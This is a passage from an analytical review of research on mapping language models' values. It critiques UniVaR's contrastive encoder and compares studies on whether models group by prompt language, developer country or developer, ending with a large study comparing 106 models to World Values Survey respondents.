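The method does discourage the encoder from relying on topic. The two views usually contain different questions, so recognising that an answer is about abortion doesn't help the encoder find the match. The clusters on UniVaR's map are therefore less likely to correspond to topics.

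### What else two views have in common

The loss has no term for values, so encoding any trait that appears in both views and is rare in other pairs will lower the loss. Such traits include a stock opening phrase, frequent lists or refusals to give advice. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder will keep irrelevant information if the views share it, and they rely on translation and paraphrasing to remove most of it.

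The way the views are built may even favour style over opinions. If the program draws questions at random, two single-question views will concern the same one of the 87 values about one time in 87, so a model's opinion on abortion will rarely help the encoder. A general outlook, such as deference to authority, will help if it appears in answers on many topics, and a stock opening phrase will help almost every time.

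The problem is worst when two pairs have the same values. Suppose a model has identical values in German and French, and a batch contains only one pair from each language. An encoder that recorded only values could do no better than chance, with a loss of log 2, or 0.69. If it also picked up a trace of wording that made the right match more similar by 0.2, the probability of a correct match would rise to 0.88 and the loss would fall to 0.13. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards wording when values agree. UniVaR also can't test whether a model has different values in different languages, because its training labels already treat them as different.

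For these reasons, the separation between pairs on the map is partly trained in. But the loss doesn't directly train the encoder to group models by language, because the labels treat Mixtral's German answers and Aya's German answers as different, just as they treat German and Arabic answers as different. If several models' German answers still end up together, they must have something in common, which could be German culture or a trace of the German language that survives translation.

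### Recognising the model and the language

The team's main test is whether UniVaR's vectors can be used to identify which model-language pair gave an answer. The questions came from four sources not used in training: Schwartz's revised questionnaire, the WVS, a cross-cultural survey called GLOBE, and ValuePrism, a dataset of situations linked to values, rights and duties. All 15 models answered, and NLLB translated their answers into English.

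The researchers identified the pair in two ways. The first looks at the 50 answers with the most similar vectors and picks the pair that is most common among them. The second is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the finished vectors. It can find information that is present in the vectors even if it has little effect on the distances between them. The scores are percentages, averaged so that every pair counts equally:

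| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe, first guess | Linear probe, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.78 | 0.78 | 7.8 |
| Nomic Embed v1 | 1.03 | 7.11 | 33.29 |
| LaBSE, the best general encoder | 4.03 | 11.76 | 47.48 |
| UniVaR | 20.37 | 18.67 | 61.70 |

With nearest neighbours, UniVaR is about five times as accurate as LaBSE. The comparison is unfair because UniVaR was trained to sort answers by model and language, and the general encoders weren't. For a general encoder, an answer's nearest neighbours are probably other models' answers to the same question. The linear probe gives every encoder some training on the task, and UniVaR's advantage over LaBSE then shrinks to 18.67 against 11.76. Much of the information was therefore already in the general encoders' vectors, and contrastive training gave it more influence on the distances between them. A better comparison would use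 an encoder trained on answers paired in the same way but unrelated to values.

An encoder that recognised only the language would also score about 20%. If it always identified the language correctly and picked one of that language's models at random, it would be right 1/m of the time in a language with m models. The accuracies for that language's m pairs would then sum to m × 1/m = 1, so the average over all pairs would be the number of languages divided by the number of pairs, which is 25/127, or 19.7%.

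UniVaR's appendix lists more than ten models only for English, so an encoder that always knew the language could place the right model-language pair in its top ten about 96% of the time. UniVaR does so 61.7% of the time, so it must often get the language wrong, and some of its accuracy probably comes from recognising models. Separate scores for language and model would show how much each contributes, but the published tables give only the combined figure.

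Cahyawijaya and colleagues also varied the maximum number of answers in a view. Accuracy was 18.68% with one answer, 20.37% with five, 19.99% with 20 and 18.01% with 80. If UniVaR relied mainly on opinions, large views might help, because two sets of 80 answers cover many of the same values. The lower accuracy with 80 may therefore mean that UniVaR relies mainly on something else. However, the test uses single answers, and they suggest that encoders trained on large views had too little practice with those. The results don't favour either explanation.

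### The map

The researchers drew the map with a version of UniVaR trained on up to five answers per view. They encoded each question-answer pair from the four test sets and projected the vectors with UMAP. Answers in the same language mostly cluster together, even when they come from different models. Chinese, Japanese and Korean are close to one another. So are German, French and Spanish, and so are Arabic, Indonesian and Malay. English is relatively far from French, German, Italian and Spanish.

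Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute the first group to shared Confucian and Buddhist values, the second to European values and the third to Islamic values. They also note that English-speaking societies form a group of their own on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which they print next to theirs. They compare the two by eye, without measuring how closely the maps agree. On their conference poster, they claim that UniVaR's distances correlate strongly with those of human values, but they support this with two pairs of example answers and no correlation coefficient.

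The team also came up with its explanations after seeing the map. With 25 languages, there are 300 pairs, and a reader who knows some history could explain why many of them would be close. The explanation for the third group would also place Persian near Arabic, but the team doesn't discuss where Persian falls. The distance between English and the other European languages is a gap between UMAP clusters, and the previous section showed that such gaps are unreliable. Distances between the original vectors would be better evidence.

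Going by the appendix, all 15 models answered in English, nine in Chinese, and only ChatGPT in Malay, Thai, Tagalog, Swahili, Haitian Creole and Quechua. The map therefore can't show that different models agree in those last six languages. However, none of the eight training models answered in Korean or Malay, so UniVaR did not learn the positions of those two languages from labels for them, and the map is more than a copy of its training data.

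### Can a translation give away its original language?

Translation leaves traces in a text, such as unusual word order or word choice, which are called translationese. These traces could make answers cluster by language even if every model had the same values. They could also place related languages near one another, which would look much like a map of culture.

Translations can keep strong traces of the original language. In *Found in Translation*, Rabinovich, Ordan and Wintner (2017) reconstructed the family tree of several languages using only texts translated from them. This worked even when the texts had been translated twice.

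Machine translation also leaves traces of the source language. In *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation*, Murauer, Tschuggnall and Specht (2021) used Google's and Microsoft's systems to translate sentences from nine languages into English, and added sentences originally written in English. They trained a classifier to identify the original language from short sequences of characters. On texts of 5 to 50 words, it was right 34% of the time for Google and 44% for Microsoft, compared with 10% by chance. On texts of more than 1,000 words, it was right over 99% of the time. Both systems have changed since, and NLLB may leave weaker or different traces. But each of UniVaR's training views could contain several answers, so the encoder often had more text to learn from than a single short passage.

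English may be on its own on the map because only the English answers were not translated. In the partial results that Murauer and colleagues print for short texts translated by Google, the classifier recognised 178 of the untranslated English documents, compared with 57 translated from German, 72 from Dutch and 86 from Spanish. It also often mistook German for Dutch, a related language, so German, French and Spanish could be close together on the map because their translations read alike.

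Chinese, Japanese and Korean belong to three different language families, but NLLB translates all three into English less accurately than most of the other languages. They score between 55.1 and 56.2 for overlap with human translations, whereas 19 of the other languages score between 59.1 and 71.3. (Thai scores 56.8 and Quechua 33.9.) Similar translation errors could draw the three together. Nobody has shown that they do, but the team's results don't rule it out.

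Arabic's position is the hardest to explain this way. Indonesian and Malay are closely related, but Arabic is unrelated to them, and NLLB translates all three fairly well. If the distances between their vectors are as short as those on the map, Arabic's closeness to the other two is the map's best evidence of a cultural effect, although it is only one case.

The questions are another possible source of traces. UniVaR encodes each answer together with its question, and Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe translating both back into English. A question would then have gone from English into Chinese and back, and the same altered wording would accompany every model's answer in Chinese. The encoder could recognise Chinese from the question alone. A simple check would be to pair every answer with the original English question and see whether the embeddings still separate by language.

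One result suggests that translation doesn't fully explain why answers separate by language. Aya 101 and JAIS, an Arabic-English model, learned from large amounts of translated text, and their answers lie close together whatever the language. NLLB translated their answers too, so if traces of its translation were enough to separate the languages, these answers should have separated as well. Aya is especially strong evidence because its answers in each of 12 languages were labelled as different during the encoder's training, yet they still did not end up far apart. The separation in other models must therefore come partly from the answers themselves. The team thinks this suggests that translation-heavy models reflect local cultures less. But a model trained on text translated from English may also write French with English phrasing, which would disappear when its answers are translated back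 into English. The values could then be the same in both kinds of model.

### What the controls exclude

The team first tries to stop the encoder from relying on exact wording by translating and paraphrasing the training data. Translation into English removes differences in script and vocabulary. According to the appendix, Mixtral paraphrased only the questions, before the models answered them. This makes the encoder less dependent on how a question is worded, but each model's phrasing of its answers went into the training data unchanged except for translation.

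A model's phrasing identifies it very well. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a text encoder to tell apart answers to general prompts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, where chance would be 20%. Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced the accuracy, so much of the difference is in word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the answers, so even paraphrasing UniVaR's answers might not have removed these differences between models.

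Other studies suggest that these traces are easier to remove. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) reports that paraphrasing changes style much more than content, and that classifiers then often attribute the text to the wrong author. The two findings may be compatible, since a classifier trained only on original texts can fail on rewritten ones even if they still contain clues that a new classifier could learn. UniVaR was trained on translated answers, so it could have learned any clues that survive translation. Length may also matter. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found characteristic patterns of words and syntax in texts of about 300 to 500 words, but warns that shorter texts may not contain enough of them. Many of UniVaR's answers are shorter than that.

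As a more direct control, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested UniVaR on prompts unrelated to values. These came from LIMA, a collection of general instructions, such as a request for a text-search algorithm in Python. If UniVaR recognised a model's general style, it should do so here too. The paper reports that its accuracy instead fell from 18.01–20.37% on value questions, depending on the version of UniVaR, to 2.55–2.60% on LIMA. The general encoders' accuracy rose from 1.03–4.03% to 2.64–6.58%, so the LIMA answers contained clues to their source that UniVaR mostly did not use.

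This is the team's best evidence. It rules out the possibility that the encoder relies on a style that appears equally in everything a model writes. If the LIMA questions were translated through the same 25 languages and back, which the team doesn't specify, it is also evidence against the encoder relying on general traces of translation. Classifiers don't always lose this much accuracy on new prompts. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers for four models on one collection of prompts and tested them on three others, and accuracy never fell below 88%.

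LIMA differs from the training data in more than its lack of values, though. Mixtral wrote the training questions, many of which ask whether someone should do something, and the answers are mostly short advice. A model may have a recognisable way of giving advice, such as recommending a professional or listing points to consider, that wouldn't appear in a Python program. UniVaR could learn this habit without learning any values, and its accuracy would still fall on LIMA. Sun and colleagues used only broad prompt collections, so their classifiers had seen many kinds of answers. A closer control would use requests for advice on questions with little moral importance, such as whether to fry onions in butter or oil. If UniVaR still failed to recognise the models, that would be strong evidence that it responds to values.

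Results on four sets of test questions show that UniVaR isn't limited to the questions it was trained on. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy was 21.10% on the WVS questions, 17.53% on Schwartz's questionnaire, 21.34% on GLOBE and 21.51% on ValuePrism. Cahyawijaya and colleagues note that the last two overlap least with the values used in training. The map also looked similar for each set, so it is unlikely that one questionnaire produced the pattern. But Mixtral wrote both the training and test questions, so they are similar in form, and a model's way of giving advice would carry over from one to the other as easily as its values.

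To test for translationese, the team tried to predict the original language of European Parliament speeches from their English versions. Given only the official English translation, UniVaR was right 8.43% of the time, while the general encoders scored between 12.34% and 17.59%. The team then put the same material into the question-and-answer form UniVaR was trained on, with a machine translation in the question and the official translation as the answer. UniVaR's accuracy doubled to 17.12%. Nomic Embed, the encoder UniVaR started from, reached 21.66%.

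So UniVaR is less sensitive to translationese than most general encoders, but the difference is small when the input looks like its training data. The test covers only single sentences in European languages, and the official translations weren't made by NLLB, so it can't show whether traces of NLLB's translations from Chinese, Korean or Arabic affect the map.

### Do the distances match the values in the answers?

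Besides testing what UniVaR ignores, the team looked for signs that it responds to values, first by comparing answers. When asked in English whether to take an experimental vaccine, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't give personal medical advice and recommended seeing a doctor. In Chinese, it recommended vaccination for anyone eligible. The researchers describe this as a contrast between freedom of choice and social responsibility, but the English answer could equally be a standard refusal. In a clearer example, Aya's Chinese answer about marijuana warned of prison or the death penalty, while JAIS's English answer listed risks and benefits.

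Ten such examples can't show how often distance corresponds to a difference in values, and two pairs appear as examples of both distant and close models. The team presents ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese as distant models with contrasting values on vaccination, but also as close models with shared values on a question about saving Hitler from death. SeaLLM in English and ChatGPT in Indonesian also appear in both lists. A pair can be both distant and close if the distances are between individual answers, but not if they are between models, as the team describes them. A better test would be to have people who don't know the distances judge which answers express similar values, and then compare their judgements with UniVaR's distances.

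The second approach was to change a model and see whether its answers moved on the map. The team trained Phi-2, a small English-language model, to prefer answers that ChatGLM and SeaLLM had given in Chinese over answers given in English. Phi-2's answers moved from the English area towards the Chinese one, and their content changed too. When Phi-2 was asked how important it was that friends and family could rely on it, its answer changed from not very important to very important after 1,000 training steps.

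This shows that UniVaR can detect a deliberate change in a model, as a useful map must. But the Chinese and English answers differed in wording as well as values, and Phi-2 seems to have learned both. After 3,000 steps, one of its answers explained that laughing at jokes "can promote the promotion of friendship", which reads like a poor translation. To separate the two effects, one could train one copy of a model to reverse its priorities without changing its phrasing, and another to change only its phrasing. If UniVaR measures values, only the first copy should move far on the map.

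### Encoders without labels for values

UniVaR's designers chose a space without named values because they think questionnaires with 10 or 19 dimensions leave out too much. But mistakes are harder to notice in an unnamed space, because someone has to read the answers to tell whether a direction records respect for authority or polite refusals.

More recent work has mostly kept named values. *EAVIT* (2025) uses language models to identify which human values a text expresses. The map by Zhang and colleagues keeps Schwartz's ten values and takes its reference space from people who answered the WVS, so labels for models don't shape it. They group the human respondents using all ten scores, before any projection, and name each group after its three highest values. Neither approach trains an encoder to separate the models it will later compare. A reader can check a claim about security or tradition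 against the answers more easily than a position in UniVaR's space, though a named score can still be wrong, as the comparisons of judge labels with people's own values showed.

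## Do models group by language, by country of origin or by developer?

How models group depends on the questions they are asked. On disputes between China and the United States, their answers differ by both the developer's country and the language of the prompt. The two effects are about equally large in the most carefully balanced study. On general moral questions, models from the two countries give similar answers. Models from different developers within one country also differ, but most studies include only one or two models per developer, too few to separate a developer's influence from the quirks of a single model.

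Answers grouped by language in UniVaR's map, but its axes are unnamed, so the map can't show which values separate the groups. Other maps have named axes or are based on judgements about named people.

### GPT models on a map of countries

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus*, 2024) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The models are now old, but later researchers have reused the study's design.

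The team fitted PCA to 393,536 people's answers to the ten survey questions behind the map. The two axes captured 39% of the variation. The team then calculated each model's position from its answers to the same questions, so the models did not affect the axes. Every prompt was in English and told the model to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. Each model's position, except GPT-3's, is an average over ten such wordings.

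All five models were on the self-expression side, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models differed more on the traditional-secular axis, with no steady trend from older to newer versions. Since the prompt told the models to answer as an average human being, these positions may reflect how they represent an average person more than how they would answer as themselves.

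Tao and colleagues suggest that the English prompts, the training text or the values of the American development team could explain the result. Their design can't separate these explanations, because the prompt language and the developer were the same for every model.

They also told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance to the country's real position from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71% of the 107 countries and territories. The distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* reports similar gains for open models. In this 2026 study, prompts found by software improved the average match further but still failed for some countries.

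Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models, including four from Chinese developers, again only in English. Ten models answered enough questions to have a position, and all ten were on the self-expression side. On the other axis, the four Chinese models averaged 1.92 and the six Western ones −0.29, but almost all of this difference comes from two small Qwen models, at 3.77 and 3.96. The other two Chinese models, at −0.60 and 0.53, are well within the Western range.

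Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training text explains the models' Western positions, partly because AceGPT, a model tuned on Arabic text, did not move towards Arab countries. This is weak evidence because it depends on one model and one invented answer. AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride, so Nguyen and Ahmad could place it only by filling in the midpoint of the scale, which put it near East Asian and Eastern European countries. AceGPT might also have answered differently if asked in Arabic.

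### Separating language from model

To separate these influences, researchers need to ask every model the same questions in every language. Suppose models A and B answer questions about a dispute between China and the United States, scored from −2 (strongly pro-China) to +2 (strongly pro-US):

| | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | −0.4 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
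| Average | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

The model effect is the difference between the row averages, 1.2. The language effect is the difference between the column averages, a shift of −1.0 from English to Chinese. The interaction is the difference between the two models' language effects. Model A shifts by −0.8 and model B by −1.2, so the interaction is −0.4.

Squared deviations from the overall average show how much each effect contributes. They add up to 2.48, of which the model effect accounts for 1.44 (58%), the language effect for 1.00 (40%) and the interaction for 0.04 (2%). For a map, a researcher can repeat this calculation for every number in the value profiles and add up the results. This shows whether model or language accounts for more of the spread among the dots, without relying on how the clusters look.

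Missing cells can distort the result. If A doesn't support Chinese, the Chinese average is just B's score, −1.6. The apparent language effect then grows from −1.0 to −1.7, and the apparent model effect from 1.2 to 1.6. If the researcher has only A's English answers and B's Chinese ones, the difference is 2.2, the sum of both effects, and the researcher can't tell from the data how much comes from language and how much from the model.

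Interactions are also harder to measure, because the standard error of the interaction is twice that of either main effect if the errors in the cells are independent and have the same variance. Even with a complete table, estimating the effect of country requires several models from each country, since A and B may also differ in size, age and developer.

### Political figures in six languages

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, compares how 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people. The latest version appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, but the answers date from late 2024. The researchers first asked each model to describe a person, for example "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then gave the description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale,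 how positively the description portrayed the person. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because the first prompt doesn't ask for an opinion.

The PCA map has one dot for each pair of model and language. Its first axis accounts for 54.7% of the variance, and the researchers interpret it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounts for 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. Answers in English, French and Spanish are mostly towards the progressive end, as are those from Google's Gemini. Jais and Silma, two models designed for Arabic, are at the conservative end.

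The map shows differences by both language and region, but it can't fully separate them because the researchers asked each model only in languages it officially supports. By their list, that covers 68 of the 114 possible pairs of model and language. Only six models answered in all six languages, and of those only Qwen comes from outside the West. No model from Russia, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia answered in French or Spanish. The French average would therefore look more Western than the Russian one even if the prompt language had no effect.

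Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that language and region are closely linked, and they didn't try to identify causes. In their most striking comparison, which varies both language and region, American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. A cleaner comparison would use only the English answers, which all 19 models gave, or only the six models that answered in every language.

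Since each model rates its own description, a language effect may come from what the model writes in Chinese or from how it rates Chinese text. Using one model to rate all the descriptions would show which.

The best evidence for differences between developers comes from comparing American models answering in English, which keeps country and language constant. Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and environmental protection more than the other American models did, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Chinese developers' models also differed when answering in Chinese, with Alibaba's Qwen more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

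The map doesn't show how large these differences are, because 54.7% is a share of the variation, not its size. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, acknowledged in an interview that the effects may be relatively small in isolation (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

### Chinese and American models on disputed topics

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, tested every model in both English and Mandarin. The current version of their study covers five Chinese models, five American ones and one French one, most of them from 2026. The questions covered seven topics, and each had a reversed version. For example, one version said that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other said the opposite. A model that agrees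 with everything therefore scores 0 on average. Each model answered each version 64 times in each language, for a total of 19,712 answers.

On the scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones 0.12, a gap of 0.87. Switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models towards China, by 0.84 on average. Guey and colleagues describe the effects of country and language as additive, meaning that the language shift is about the same for models from either country. Switching to Portuguese moved the models by only 0.12, so most of the Mandarin shift isn't a general effect of switching from English.

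All five Chinese models scored below all five American ones. If origin made no difference, a complete separation like this would happen by chance about once in 126 times. But the highest Chinese score (GLM, −0.35) is only just below the lowest American score (Google's Gemini, −0.28). Scores within each country also span about 0.8 points, almost as much as the difference between the two countries' averages. A developer's country is therefore a poor guide to the position of any one model.

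The gap between the countries also varies widely by topic:

| Topic | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar dominance and the BRICS countries | −1.02 | −1.16 | 0.14 |
| Trade and tariffs | −0.39 | −0.77 | 0.38 |
| Technology and semiconductors | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Belt and Road, China's infrastructure programme abroad | 0.23 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| South China Sea | 0.14 | −0.94 | 1.08 |
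| Xinjiang | 0.19 | −0.99 | 1.18 |
| Taiwan | 0.82 | −0.68 | 1.50 |

A map based on the dollar question would hardly separate the two countries' models, while one based on the Taiwan question would separate them clearly. But each topic has only one question and its reversal, so the table can't show whether another question about Taiwan would give the same gap.

Guey and colleagues also ran PCA with one dot per model and 14 numbers per dot, seven for each language. The first axis, which they call an origin axis, accounts for 50% of the variance and runs from DeepSeek, the most pro-China model, to GPT-4o-mini, the most pro-US one. Language was unlikely to form an axis because each dot combines both languages and PCA subtracts any shift that all the models share. On the map by Buyl and colleagues, each language has its own dots, so a shift between languages can separate the dots even if all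 the models share it. Whether models seem to group by country or by language depends partly on what each dot represents.

### General values show less grouping

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) also used a complete design but found that a model's country of origin had little effect. They gave ten American and ten Chinese models a questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and 19 WVS questions about whether acts like divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. Each model answered in both English and Chinese, sometimes as a Chinese person, sometimes as an American and sometimes with no assigned nationality.

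The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of people in the United States and China, after removing differences in how they used the rating scale. The models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese respondents on both surveys. On the WVS questions, their cosine similarity was 0.30 higher with Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in a respondent's own language raised similarity by 0.042, assigning the respondent's nationality by 0.038, and using a model from the respondent's country by 0.008.

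The choice of topic may explain why these results differ from those of Guey and colleagues. In their study, the gap between countries was 0.14 on one topic and 1.50 on another, with the same models, scale and method. A developer or government may care a great deal about a model's answers on Taiwan and very little about its answers on divorce. The measures also differ. Haslett and colleagues report how close models are to two groups of people, and two models can be equally close to Americans even though their answers differ from each other.

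*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also finds that language matters little for general values. Ten American and Chinese models answered a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire in English and Chinese, and each model's scores in the two languages correlated at 0.954 to 0.991. Like the high rank correlations discussed earlier, these figures may mostly reflect the broad ranking of values that most models share. Subtracting the models' average profile before computing the correlations would show whether each model's distinctive priorities also hold across languages.

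Other studies find that the effect of language depends on the model. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), American models matched American culture better in English and Chinese culture better in Chinese, while Chinese models showed the opposite pattern. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) tested four models on 12 values promoted in China. Support for patriotism was higher in Chinese than in English, and Mistral and InternLM3 shifted the most.

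A large shift between languages isn't necessarily caused by language itself. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) gives an example of Mistral-7B rating the same dilemma differently in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. But when Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of their English prompts, Mistral-7B moved 2.41 units, further than any other model, so it may be sensitive to any change in the prompt. A fair test compares the shift between languages with the shift between several wordings in one language.

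### Training text, tuning and refusals

When one model answers differently in Chinese and English, the difference might come from its training text, because the developer is the same but the model learned the two languages from different texts. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, supports this explanation. It links state control of the media to what models learn, and reports that commercial models answer more positively about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

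However, developers also tune their models on examples in several languages, and the Chinese examples may encourage different answers from the English ones. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found that Chinese models gave answers in line with the Chinese state's framing 18.7% of the time in Chinese and 7.1% in English, according to one of its two judge models. The paper notes that, for this reason, such a difference can't show whether training text or later tuning is responsible. Earlier work by Pan and Xu found that origin had a much larger effect than language, but in this study the two effects were comparable, and the effect of language was larger in percentage points.

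Comparing a base model with its tuned version helps isolate the effect of tuning, because both have the same initial training. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared four such pairs. Scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the questionnaire's scale. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed models during tuning and found that training on example answers largely set the values they expressed. Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed those values little.

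Tuning doesn't move all models the same way, and the direction doesn't seem to depend on the developer's country. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined conflicts between cultural norms and personal preferences. Tuning made Llama, from the United States, and Qwen, from China, more likely to put preferences first, while it moved DeepSeek, from China, and Mistral, from France, towards following norms. This evidence is at most suggestive because it covers only four model families.

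Base models are also difficult to question. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) found that most of 24 chat models scored left of centre on political tests, while five base models did not. But Rozado considered the base models' results inconclusive because the models often failed to answer coherently. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-8B chose the same answer option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every test set. A model that does this is probably responding to the format of the questions more than to their content. Part of the distance between a base model and its tuned version on a map may therefore reflect the tuned model's ability to answer questions at all.

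Refusals can create groups too, because developers decide which topics their models should avoid. Haslett and colleagues had to exclude five of their 20 models from the main WVS comparison because those models always refused some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable. When the prompt assigned a nationality, they had to exclude only three, so adding a persona changed which models were compared as well as how they answered. Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place Llama 3.1 8B because it refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings.

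Counting refusals or neutral answers as the middle of the scale lets a map include models that often give them, but can misplace those models. ByteDance's Seed stayed neutral in 57.7% of its answers to Guey and colleagues. Counting these as 0 gives it a score of about −0.72, which is near the average for the Chinese models and reflects what a user will usually see. Its other answers, which show its position when it takes one, average −1.70, close to the pro-China end of the scale. A map that uses either score should also show how often the model declined to take a side.

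## Do models share one set of values, and how far is it from people's?

Language models agree with one another on broad value questions more than people do, and most studies place them some distance from the average person. But the evidence doesn't show that they share a single narrow set of values. Their distance from people is also uncertain, because the largest study questioned models under conditions that no human respondent faced.

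Claims that models have converged often combine three findings: that different models agree, that each model answers steadily, and that models are far from people. Any one of these can hold without the others. Suppose two models each answer a question in two contexts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average answers in two countries are 40 and 60:

| What holds | Model A's answers | Model B's answers | Gap between the models' averages | Range within each model | Distance to the nearest country |
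|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 20, 60 | 20, 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Steadiness only | 40, 40 | 60, 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance only | 0, 20 | 80, 100 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| All three | 95, 95 | 95, 95 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Zhang and colleagues claim that advanced models fit the last row, with models from different developers sharing a concentrated core of values that lies outside the range of human diversity. Their September 2026 preprint is the largest study of the question, but its tables support only part of the claim.

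### The study of 106 models

The team asked 23 closed and 83 open models 242 questions from the latest wave of the WVS (2017–2022). They asked each question in 625 contexts, each describing a situation with a different combination of four pressures (economic hardship, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy), each at one of five levels. Each model therefore has 625 value profiles, one per context.

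Five language models labelled the questions with Schwartz's ten values, and each label was decided by majority vote. A question has a weight of +1 for a value if a high answer supports it, −1 if a high answer goes against it and 0 if the two are unrelated. A model's score on a value is the weighted sum of its average answers. For example, if a model's average answers are 0.9 to a question with a weight of +1 for tradition and 0.1 to one with a weight of −1, those two questions add 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to its tradition score.

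The human profiles come from about 95,000 WVS respondents. The researchers sorted 20,000 of them into five clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups, then assigned each remaining respondent to the cluster of the most similar person in that sample. The largest cluster, the "Curious Idealist", has 37.1% of respondents. The "Quiet Conformist" (24.4%) scores low on every value, and the "Conventional Authority" (14.4%) scores high on power and near zero on stimulation. The "Driven Achiever" has 13.7%. The smallest, the "Dynamic Challenger" (10.5%), scores high on stimulation (0.85), power (0.69) and self-direction (0.65). These names are only a loose guide, since the preprint's text describes the Curious Idealist as high in stimulation and self-direction, but its table lists power, universalism and conformity as that cluster's top values.

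In the UMAP plot, people form one broad cloud and the models form compact groups at its edge. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization". They attribute it to safety training and to compressing huge amounts of text into a limited number of parameters, but they don't test the second explanation.

Zhang and colleagues report about 31.8 million queries, but asking 106 models 242 questions in 625 contexts takes 16.0 million. This discrepancy needs a correction or an explanation. The higher figure is exactly double the total if 242 × 625 is rounded to 150,000 queries per model. Perhaps every model answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues don't say so in the preprint.

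### Shift and spread

To compare a model with a country, the researchers treat each as a cloud of profiles. The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how much effort it takes to turn one cloud into the other. Moving a profile costs the square of the distance it travels, and W₂ is the square root of the lowest possible average cost. If both clouds are Gaussian, meaning bell-shaped in every direction, there is an exact formula:

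W₂² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average profiles, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term is the shift between the two averages. The second is the difference in the size and shape of the clouds, or spread. With only one value, the formula becomes

W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are standard deviations. Suppose people average 0.5 on a value with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The shift contributes 0.09 and the spread 0.01. W₂ is then about 0.32, and the shift accounts for 90% of its square.

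Most models were further from even their closest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). About 91.9% of the squared gap came from shift, so models differ from people mainly in their average scores, rather than in being more uniform.

The distance between the two most different countries, 0.484, is a low threshold for a single model because country averages hide most of the differences between individuals. The preprint gives 0.527 as the average distance between individual people. One person with fixed answers is a cloud with no spread, so by the formula, that person's squared distance from a population is the squared distance to the population's average plus the population's total variance. Averaged over everyone in the population, this equals the mean squared distance between two random members. A typical respondent would therefore be at least 0.527 from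 the human sample as a whole, which is more than the distance between the two most different countries.

A better comparison is between a model's distance from the global human average and the distances of individual people. Of the 22 models in the preprint's main table (the text counts 21), 20 are further from that average than the human figure of 0.527, so most do seem to be further out than a typical person. But six of the 22, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, are closer to the average than the centre of the Dynamic Challenger cluster is, and that cluster contains about one respondent in ten. ByteDance's Doubao, at 0.536, is only slightly above the human figure. These results are hard to reconcile with the statement that closed models lie entirely beyond the human boundary.

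### Is there one narrow core?

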